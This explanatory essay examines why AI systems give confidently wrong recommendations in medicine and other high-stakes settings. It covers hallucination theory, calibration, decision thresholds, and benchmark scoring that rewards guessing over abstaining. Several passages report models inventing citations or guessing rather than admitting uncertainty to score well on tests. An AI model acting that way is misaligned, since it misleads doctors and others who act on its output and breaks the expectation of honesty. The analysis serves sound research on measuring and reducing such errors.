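# Confidently Wrong AI Recommendations in High-Stakes Decisions: Hallucination, Models That Are Too Simple or Too Complex, and How to Check an Output Before Acting on It

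## What counts as a wrong recommendation, and when it matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise on diagnoses, court filings, benefit claims, loans and military plans. They may produce a risk score beside a patient's name, a ranked list of applicants, or a draft brief with the case citations already in place. Each of these is a recommendation, meaning an output that a person or another system may act on. A wrong recommendation often looks exactly like a right one, and how it goes wrong depends a good deal on the kind of model that produced it.

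### How the models work

A predictive model maps the facts of a case to a score or a class. Its developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure searches for the settings that bring the model's scores closest to those outcomes. In the simplest design, the model multiplies each fact (age, blood pressure, a laboratory value) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which a doctor might see as an 8% risk. Such a model cannot invent a court case or a clinical trial, because it produces only a number. The number can still mislead, either because the model is too simple to represent the real pattern or because it has fitted chance patterns in its training data.

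A generative model produces new text, images or code by sampling from a distribution that it learned from examples. A language model does this with text by computing a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw can depart from the most likely token. Suppose the text so far is "The pain is most likely", and the model assigns 60% to "muscular" and 25% to "cardiac". The software draws one token, later tokens build on it, and the reader sees a plain assertion without the probabilities behind it. Even the 60% is only the probability that "muscular" comes next in this sort of text, not the probability that the pain is muscular.

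Developers first pretrain such a model on a large body of text, producing a base model that continues whatever text it receives in the manner of its training data. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more probable. Both models generate text by the same sampling process, which does not check whether a finished sentence is true. Some products add such a check, for instance by searching for documents.

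### False statements that look true

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by a generative model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Anyone who saw only one of those answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

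The birthday is an extrinsic hallucination, one that contradicts the training data or the outside world. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contained the word, which has one D. A reader can catch an intrinsic error by comparing the output with the input, such as a summary that reports no allergies with a record that lists penicillin. To catch an invented drug trial, the reader has to check an outside source.

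Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. In older work on summarization, an "extrinsic" hallucination was any statement that the source document neither supports nor refutes, even a true one. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) relays a proposal to separate hallucination from factuality by judging factuality against an outside authority and hallucination only against the evidence that the model was supposed to use.

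In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to decide in advance which reference settles what is true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard, and a claim the reference cannot settle counts as unknown. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is wrong according to the prompt but true in the real world. Similarly, if a patient's record lists a daily aspirin and the patient reports having stopped, someone has to decide which source takes precedence before anyone can mark the model's summary right or wrong. A vendor's claim of "40% fewer hallucinations" also means little until the vendor names the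 reference.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning wrong answers that express no doubt. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. The narrower definition makes sense for anyone about to act on an answer, because "I am not sure, but maybe" at least prompts the reader to check.

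### The quarrel over the word

In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" instead of "hallucination" for confidently presented false content, and notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. But "confabulation" also describes something human, since clinicians use it for the false memories with which some patients fill a gap, without meaning to deceive. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for an error that survives every rewording of the question that they tried. If some rewording brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion.

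In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination". They use it in Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. They argue that Macbeth hallucinates a dagger because his normally reliable eyesight has failed him, whereas a language model has no eyesight to fail and produces true and false sentences by the same process. They also worry that saying machines hallucinate shifts blame away from the people who build and use them.

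*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. That objection to the label seems right, but it does not undermine the point about the shared process. Hicks and his co-authors are less convincing when they doubt that the outputs connect to any internal representation at all. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, point to evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Most of the literature still uses the term "hallucination", sometimes with caveats.

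### Bad advice without a false sentence

Advice can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. Liu and colleagues discuss a news article in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion, missing the analysts' forecast of $2.3 billion. A summary saying that the company beat the forecast would be a hallucination. If we change the example so that the summary gives the correct revenue but leaves out the missed forecast, it contains no false claim, but an investor who relies on it is still badly informed. A checker who only verifies each line will miss the omission.

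A recommendation can also be wrong because it is outdated. If a treatment guideline changes after a model's training data end, the model reproduces advice that was correct when its sources appeared. *HalluLens* separates answers that fit the training data but are factually wrong from hallucinations, whereas Kim and colleagues count missing recent knowledge among the causes of confabulation. The separation is useful in practice because an outdated recommendation can cite a real document that contains the advice, so finding the error requires checking the document's date as well as its existence.

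A recommendation can also be wrong because it correctly answers the wrong question, and predictive models are especially prone to this. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* describes a model that predicts whether doctors will refer a patient to have a catheter threaded into the arteries of the heart. A reader who took its score for the probability of a blocked artery would be misreading it, even if the model predicts referral very well.

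### Stated probability and the option of silence

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives each of a thousand patients a risk of 8%, about eighty of them should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every output of a cancer model by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so any measure of ranking is unchanged, but a man whose risk is 40% is told 4% and declines the biopsy. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell them apart.

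Language models pose a further obstacle because any calibration they have is in their internal probabilities, as Müller and colleagues observe, and users do not automatically see those probabilities.

Abstention, which means declining to answer or answering "I don't know", is the obvious alternative to guessing. Error counts alone can make it look too good, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Any error rate should therefore be reported with coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Abstention also has a downside in an emergency department, because the patient is still there and somebody else must now decide.

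### What raises the stakes

A wrong film recommendation wastes an evening. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) defines high-stakes decisions as those that carry a large possible loss, financial or emotional, and are hard to reverse once made. It adds that feedback on such decisions is usually "sparse and censored", so people who make them badly may not find out. This problem applies especially to automated advice.

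Feedback on chest pain decisions can be lopsided. A doctor who admits a patient needlessly sees the normal test results within a day or so, but she may never hear that a patient she sent home had a heart attack, because that patient may go to a different hospital or die at home. Even complete feedback is easy to misread. In an earthquake simulation that Kunreuther and colleagues describe, participants spent too little on protection when it worked, because they took the absence of damage as a sign that earthquakes were mild. A hospital that judged an AI tool by the complaints it received could make the same mistake.

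### When to act on a probability

Since certainty is rarely available, a decision-maker needs a rule for how much risk is enough. Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Let C_missed be the harm of failing to act when the condition is present, and C_needless the harm of acting when it is absent, each measured against the right decision for that patient. Failing to act has an expected harm of p × C_missed. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_needless. Acting is better when

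p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_needless,

which rearranges to

p > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% risk. It falls as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues use the threshold to infer how a doctor weighs the two errors. A doctor who orders a biopsy at any risk above 10% is treating a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as a needless biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives a ratio of 4 for a 20% threshold.

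The ratio is a judgment about harms, and it varies with the patient and with what the action can achieve. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of those who take it. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug cut that risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Without some threshold, a risk score cannot guide a decision, because nobody can tell whether a risk of 40% is high enough to act on.

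A hypothetical tool advises emergency doctors whether to send home a patient with chest pain. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models for this kind of work, covering triage, diagnosis, risk prediction and treatment planning. Suppose the hospital regards a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as a needless admission. Doctors should then admit anyone whose probability of a heart attack is above the threshold of 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%.

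Suppose 1,000 patients each have a true heart attack risk of 8%. Sending them all home misses 80 heart attacks, which weigh as much as 1,520 needless admissions, while admitting them all causes 920. At a risk of 3%, sending them all home misses 30 heart attacks, which weigh as much as 570 needless admissions, while admitting them all causes 970. "Send home" is therefore the wrong recommendation at 8% and the right one at 3%. One patient's outcome is very weak evidence of the quality of the advice, because 92 in 100 patients wrongly sent home would come to no harm, and 3 in 100 rightly sent home would have a heart attack.

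Suppose the invented tool advises sending a patient home, and that the true risk is 8%. If the tool is a predictive model, the screen might show "Risk of heart attack within 30 days: 8%. Send home." The doctor can immediately see that whoever configured the tool set the cut-off above 8%, perhaps at 10%, which implies that a miss is only 9 times as bad as a needless admission. Her hospital considers a miss 19 times as bad, so she admits the patient.

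If the tool is a language model, the same advice might arrive as a paragraph that cites a guideline in support: "The pain gets worse when the patient moves, which suggests a muscular cause. The heart tracing and the first blood test are normal. The patient is at low risk and can go home with a follow-up appointment." Every statement in it could be true. But "low risk" could describe 1% or 8%, and the rule gives opposite answers for those two numbers, so the doctor can't tell whether the patient's risk is above or below her 5% threshold.

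Even a genuine citation establishes only what the guideline recommends, not how likely this patient is to be having a heart attack. NIST also warns that generative systems can invent citations and chains of reasoning that make an answer look justified, and Müller and colleagues note that a citation is easier to display than to verify. The doctor could ask the tool for a probability, but it would generate "about 2%" by the same token-by-token sampling as the rest of its answer. Somebody would have to compare many such figures with the patients' outcomes before the rule could use them. The doctor also might not think to ask. In an experiment that Kunreuther and colleagues cite, only 22 percent of participants sought any information about probabilities when they evaluated risky business decisions.

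## Why a language model states facts that do not exist

The language model in the invented chest-pain example could cite a guideline that no medical body has published to support its advice. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining leads to errors like this even if every document in the training data is true. They prove that a base model that is bad at recognising true statements will also make errors when producing statements.

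### The Is-It-Valid task

The texts that a reader would find plausible can be divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of texts that contain at least one falsehood. The training documents all come from V. A base model gives every text some probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E, which is also the share of its outputs that are false.

Pretraining pushes a language model to match how often each text occurs in the wider source of its training documents, including texts missing from the sample. A model that always abstained or only recited random training documents would make no errors, but pretraining does not push a model towards either behaviour.

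Kalai and colleagues ask how well such a model could sort valid texts from false ones. In their Is-It-Valid task, half of the examples come from the same source as the training documents, and the other half are picked at random from E, the set of false texts. A valid example might be "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", and a false one "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29". The base model can be used as a classifier without extra training, by labeling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts, and an error otherwise. The share of examples this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, compared with half for a coin flip.

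The theorem connects the two error rates:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For all the texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their share of real documents.

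Suppose the only question is the birthday of one person who does not appear in the training data, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only error is the true date, which makes up half of the examples, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

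The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. The first is accepting a false text. Each false text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the examples, but an accepted one has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the task. The second is rejecting a valid text. If the classifier rejects many valid texts, a large share of real documents falls below the cut-off, and a calibrated model must put about as much of its own probability there. Little of that probability can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them below the cut-off and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false texts.

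### Why pretraining makes δ small

If δ were large enough, the right-hand side would be zero or negative, and the theorem would not imply any errors. But pretraining tends to reduce δ. The standard training objective, cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log(probability) over the training texts, so it is low when the model gives those texts high probability.

Suppose the texts above the cut-off make up 60% of real documents but the model gives them only 50% of its probability. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1, would lower the loss. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so it should not stop while this gap remains. Kalai and colleagues show that the gap, δ, equals the size of the loss's slope with respect to that multiplier, and the slope is zero at a minimum. This assumes the model is flexible enough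 to make the adjustment.

A small δ is a weak requirement that a model can meet without any knowledge. The model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, for example, had a δ of zero. There is also some direct evidence that base models are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report in which the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match its accuracy. They contrast this with post-trained models, which may be less well calibrated.

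### Facts with no pattern behind them

A language model trained on enough English can spell a word correctly in a new sentence because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot infer a stranger's birthday from text about other people. Kalai and colleagues call facts that follow no pattern arbitrary facts, and for these the bound can be estimated by counting.

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while somebody else's may appear in only one obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

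The link between the two comes from an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 emergency visits, and 50 of them have a diagnosis that appears nowhere else in the log. If one visit is removed at random, there is a 5% chance that its diagnosis is missing from the other 999, because this happens only when the visit is one of those 50. The next patient is in much the same position as the removed visit, so there is about a 5% chance that this patient's diagnosis is new to the log. The share of observations that appear only once in a sample therefore estimates the chance that the next observation will be something the sample doesn't contain.

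This means that the errors do not have to fall on the facts that appear once in the training data. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, including these singletons, and errs only on facts that never appeared. If a birthday is absent from the training data, the finished model would have been the same whatever the date was. The proof can therefore treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training ended, and no classifier can beat chance at recognising a date that had not been drawn when the model was built.

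The full bound for arbitrary facts also subtracts a sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays is about 8% at a million examples and 18% at a hundred million. The rule of thumb "20% seen once, 20% wrong" therefore applies to very large training sets.

Kalai and colleagues' result still holds when the training data includes documents that admit ignorance. A calibrated model declines to answer as often as its sources do, regardless of whether the answer is in its training data. In their construction, if the sources decline to give a certain person's birthday half the time, the model also declines half the time. Otherwise, if the real date is missing from its training data, it gives a random one.

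This suggests that the invented chest-pain tool will rarely make errors on advice that thousands of documents repeat, such as recording a heart tracing early, but will often make them on details from a single paper, such as the number of patients in a small trial. The theorem also assumes that users ask about things as often as the training documents mention them. Doctors probably don't, because they have little reason to consult a tool about what everybody knows. The tool's error rate on their questions could therefore be higher than the singleton rate implies.

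### Patterns that the model cannot represent

A model also makes errors when there is a pattern it cannot represent. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model uses only the words "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability in both sentences. If that probability is 70%, the model is wrong 30% of the time on the first sentence and 70% of the time on the second. The average error rate is 50% whatever probability the model gives "her".

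The general bound for questions with one right answer among C choices is

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt,

where opt is the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of that design can achieve. With two choices and an opt of 1/2, this again gives 1/2. More training data would not help the trigram model at all, whereas a longer context would. (Predictive models that are too simple for their task have the same trouble.)

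Miscounting letters seems to be an error of this type. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so its input does not directly contain the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues infer from this that V3 was a poor model for the task. An invented birthday is a different problem, because reasoning cannot recover a date that the model never received.

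Three other causes can lead a language model to state falsehoods. Some questions require more computation than any model could carry out, such as decrypting a securely encrypted message without the key. Other questions differ from the training data, a problem called distribution shift. A model may incorrectly answer whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead because such questions are rare in ordinary text. The most obvious cause is false training data. A base model can repeat a conspiracy theory that appears many times in its training data, though post-training reduces some of these errors.

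### Testing the link between singletons and errors

Kalai and Vempala published the first version of the singleton result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested whether real models behave as the result predicts. The singletons in a commercial model's training data are hard to count, so Miao and Kearns built datasets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared.

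Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They then had each model generate 10,000 records. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The direction fits the theory. At the top of the range, the error rate was only about half the singleton rate, which the bound allows because it subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not strictly check whether the bound held, and they found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data.

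They then trained four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. The models in today's assistants are also transformers, but far larger. Datasets with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements.

If calibration forces errors, making a model less calibrated should reduce them. To test this, Miao and Kearns took a dataset with a singleton rate of about 28% and repeated a random 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. The hallucination rate of the smaller T5 model fell by roughly 40%. Because the singleton rate stayed the same, this is good evidence that calibration has a causal role.

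The result is weaker evidence for a remedy. The 40% refers to statements that the model generated freely, not to answers to questions. Repeating some facts in training makes a model more likely to bring them up, so it makes fewer errors partly because it talks more about what it has learned well. When Miao and Kearns prompted the model for a particular person's details, its accuracy barely changed from before the repetition, while a model with ordinary training continued to improve slowly. A doctor who asks about one drug chooses the subject herself, so she would gain little from this method.

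The timing of the repetition also mattered, which the theory does not explain. Late repetition helped the T5 models but increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early. Most current assistants are closer in design to GPT-2. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, so the test was not wholly independent.

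### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli use computability theory, the study of what any program can calculate in principle, to argue for the claim in their title, which has spread widely. Imamura (2026) gives a similar but simpler argument in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A system that must answer yes or no to every such question will therefore get some wrong, however its developers built it.

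Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that language models must hallucinate. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It can report the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never invents anything.

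This is consistent with their theorem, because such a system is badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept this consequence and write that well-aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means matching the frequencies of text in the training source. An assistant that declines to guess an unknown birthday departs from those frequencies, because ordinary documents seldom contain such refusals. The answers it gives with a stated confidence of 80% can still be correct 80% of the time.

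The database with a calculator avoids errors by answering very little, which raises the question of how many questions a system must leave unanswered to avoid errors. Imamura proves a limit for one kind of question, whether a given statement in a formal theory of arithmetic is true. Some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. Imamura shows that no program can be right about every statement in the first two groups, even if it is free to abstain on the third. If such a program existed, the statements it answered "yes" to would form a computable set containing every provable statement and no refutable one, and logicians proved decades ago that no such set exists.

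A program can search through all possible proofs in order, and if a statement has a proof or a disproof, the search will eventually find it. If the statement has neither, the search runs forever. The developer can add a time limit after which the program outputs "I don't know", but the program will then abstain on some statements that have a proof it had not yet reached.

Imamura claims no new theorem in computability theory, and he says that worst-case results do not predict how often deployed systems hallucinate. The limit does not apply to some parts of mathematics, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can decide whether each statement is true. It also does not apply to birthdays, case citations and drug doses, because a finite table could hold them all. For most high-stakes recommendations, then, the obstacle to a reliable system is not computability.

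In practice, it is hard to tell which answers a model should withhold. Suppose a model faces 1,000 birthday questions and has seen the answers to 800. If it could identify the other 200 and abstain on them, it would answer only 80% of the questions but lose almost no correct answers, since a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts. Real systems cannot separate the two groups so cleanly. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice, and each model abstained when it judged its own two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer correct answers.

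### Saying anything new

Calibration leads to hallucination, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid it. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a calibrated model whose training data leave out a large part of the world must innovate, and a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that hallucinates must also innovate, because the framework assumes that all the training data are true, so any false statement must be new.

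Under the framework's assumptions, true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and each statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true. Suppose one unseen statement in a thousand is true, and 30% of the model's output consists of unseen statements. The model has no way to favour the true ones, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

Das and Srivastava's bound on hallucination does not depend on the amount of training data. Under the same assumptions, the earlier bound became weaker as the data grew, and for a large enough dataset it guaranteed nothing. That left open the possibility that more data would eventually remove hallucination. Under the new bound, extra data can help only if it leads the model to put less probability on statements it has not seen.

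The result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, which is false for much of what people use language models for. The framework counts a statement as a fact only if it can appear in the source of the training data, so a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. By that standard, a correct sum with unusual numbers could be a hallucination, and so could an accurate summary of this morning's patient, whom no training document describes. Language models are useful largely because they can extend patterns to new cases, and the result applies only where there is no pattern to extend. The Is-It-Valid theorem is more flexible because a model that has learned a pattern can recognise valid statements it has never seen, which lowers err_iiv and therefore the bound.

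### What the theory leaves out

In all of these results, every error counts the same, whether it is a wrong middle initial or a wrong dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a long biography with one false detail counts as a single error, just like one that is false throughout. Under their definition, whether a response is valid also depends only on the prompt. If somebody asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones can be valid but useless to that person.

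The theorems also give an average error rate and do not show which answers are false. Someone who knew that a base model would be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays would still not know whether a particular date was wrong. The rates are also for base models, while almost everyone uses a model after post-training, which can raise or lower them.

A more basic limit of the singleton argument is that it explains only errors caused by missing knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study whether a model that violates a constraint stated in the prompt lacked the relevant information or had it and followed the wrong inference. Most texts about suspected heart attacks recommend aspirin. Suppose the invented chest-pain tool does the same for a patient whose record lists a severe aspirin allergy. The tool had the information it needed in its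 input, and counting how often facts appear in the training data would not have predicted the mistake.

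## Why later training and scoring reward a confident guess

A base model cannot avoid errors on facts that follow no pattern, but post-training could replace many of those errors with "I don't know". Developers say they want this. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's ranking of responses, which puts a correct answer first, declining to answer second, and a wrong answer last. Assistants still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. On most of these tests, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero.

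### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Binary grading awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

An abstention always scores 0, the lowest possible score. The grader accepts some response as correct and never accepts an abstention, so if the list of candidate answers is finite, at least one has a nonzero chance of being correct. Giving the answer most likely to be correct therefore always earns the highest expected score, even when that chance is small.

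The model in the earlier example faces 1,000 birthday questions and has seen the answers to 800. If it abstains on the other 200, it scores 800. If it guesses, on average it gains about half a point (200/365) and states more than 199 false dates. Binary grading therefore ranks guessing above abstaining. It also rewards false precision, because a grader that checks for an exact date gives no credit for "sometime in autumn", even when that is true.

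Real models show the same reversal. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and has an error rate above three-quarters, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. A hospital that chose between them on accuracy would pick the model that gives more wrong answers.

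The proof shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not that tests made today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests encourage guessing because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms, and so tend to drop a technique that removes many wrong answers if it also removes a few right ones. This argument about incentives is plausible, but testing it requires experiments on the models themselves.

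### The survey of ten benchmarks

To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine of them use it and give no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which score multiple-choice answers
- BBH, which scores multiple-choice or exact-match answers
- Omni-MATH and the hardest questions in MATH, which check whether an answer is equivalent to the reference
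- Humanity's Last Exam, which mixes multiple choice with equivalence checks
- SWE-bench, which runs tests on a model's repair to a piece of software
- IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions, and combines several right-or-wrong scores

WildBench, in which a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, is the exception because an abstention can receive some credit. Even so, the grading instructions suggest that an abstention may score below a "fair" response that contains hallucinations. Language models also grade answers in Omni-MATH, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, and they occasionally accept a wrong answer that looks convincing, which slightly increases the reward for guessing.

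Many benchmarks test for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that these can offset the other benchmarks, which reward guessing. A model that abstains well would score higher on one specialised test but lower on nine famous ones. The researchers want the famous benchmarks to change their scoring instead.

### Stating the cost of an error

Their proposal is to add a confidence target, t, to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

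p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75/0.25 = 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 |

The September 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence. The Nature version correctly gives 3. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and brings back binary grading.

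This rule works like the threshold for admitting a patient. The invented hospital regards a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as a needless admission. Suppose its chest-pain tool can either advise "send home" or abstain, in which case the doctor admits the patient. A correct "send home" avoids a needless admission, and a wrong one misses a heart attack. The matching target is 0.95, because 0.95/0.05 is 19, so the tool should advise "send home" only when it is more than 95% confident that the patient is not having a heart attack.

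Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams still do. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will score best when it is harsh and a bold model when it is mild, so developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. A single model can adapt to a stated penalty and score best whether it is harsh or mild.

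In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues tested stating the scoring rule in the prompt, using SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had already found that making each model abstain when its two answers to a question disagreed reduced both errors and accuracy. With the rule stated, this two-answer method scored higher than a single answer for every model and at every penalty, including zero. At zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. A developer would have rejected the method based on ordinary accuracy alone but adopted it based on scores that included the stated penalties.

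The models also abstained more when the stated target was higher, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the two-answer method, so a program that always output "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that more than 10% of the answers given were wrong, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Clear instructions are therefore not enough to make these models cautious. Nobody in this experiment trained a model on the new scoring, so the results don't show how much such training would help.

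### What AA-Omniscience measures

One widely followed ranking, the general Intelligence Index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, now penalises wrong answers through a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The company's *AA-Omniscience* page lists the benchmark among the ten components of version 4.2 of the index. This weakens the complaint that hallucination tests never reach the main leaderboards, although the other components can still outweigh AA-Omniscience.

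*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

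The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident. Another language model then sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. A wrong answer loses 1 point, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, far too low for the chest-pain tool. A model that abstained on every question would also score 0, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

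The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is i / (p + i + a), the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers, not the share of all answers that are wrong. For example, a model with an accuracy of 68.4% fails to answer 31.6% of the questions correctly. If its hallucination rate is 70%, it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly (70% of 31.6%), and its index is about 46.

The table applies the same arithmetic to real models. For Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate follows from the other two scores, because accuracy minus the index is the share of questions the model got wrong. The last column leaves out partially correct answers. The figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

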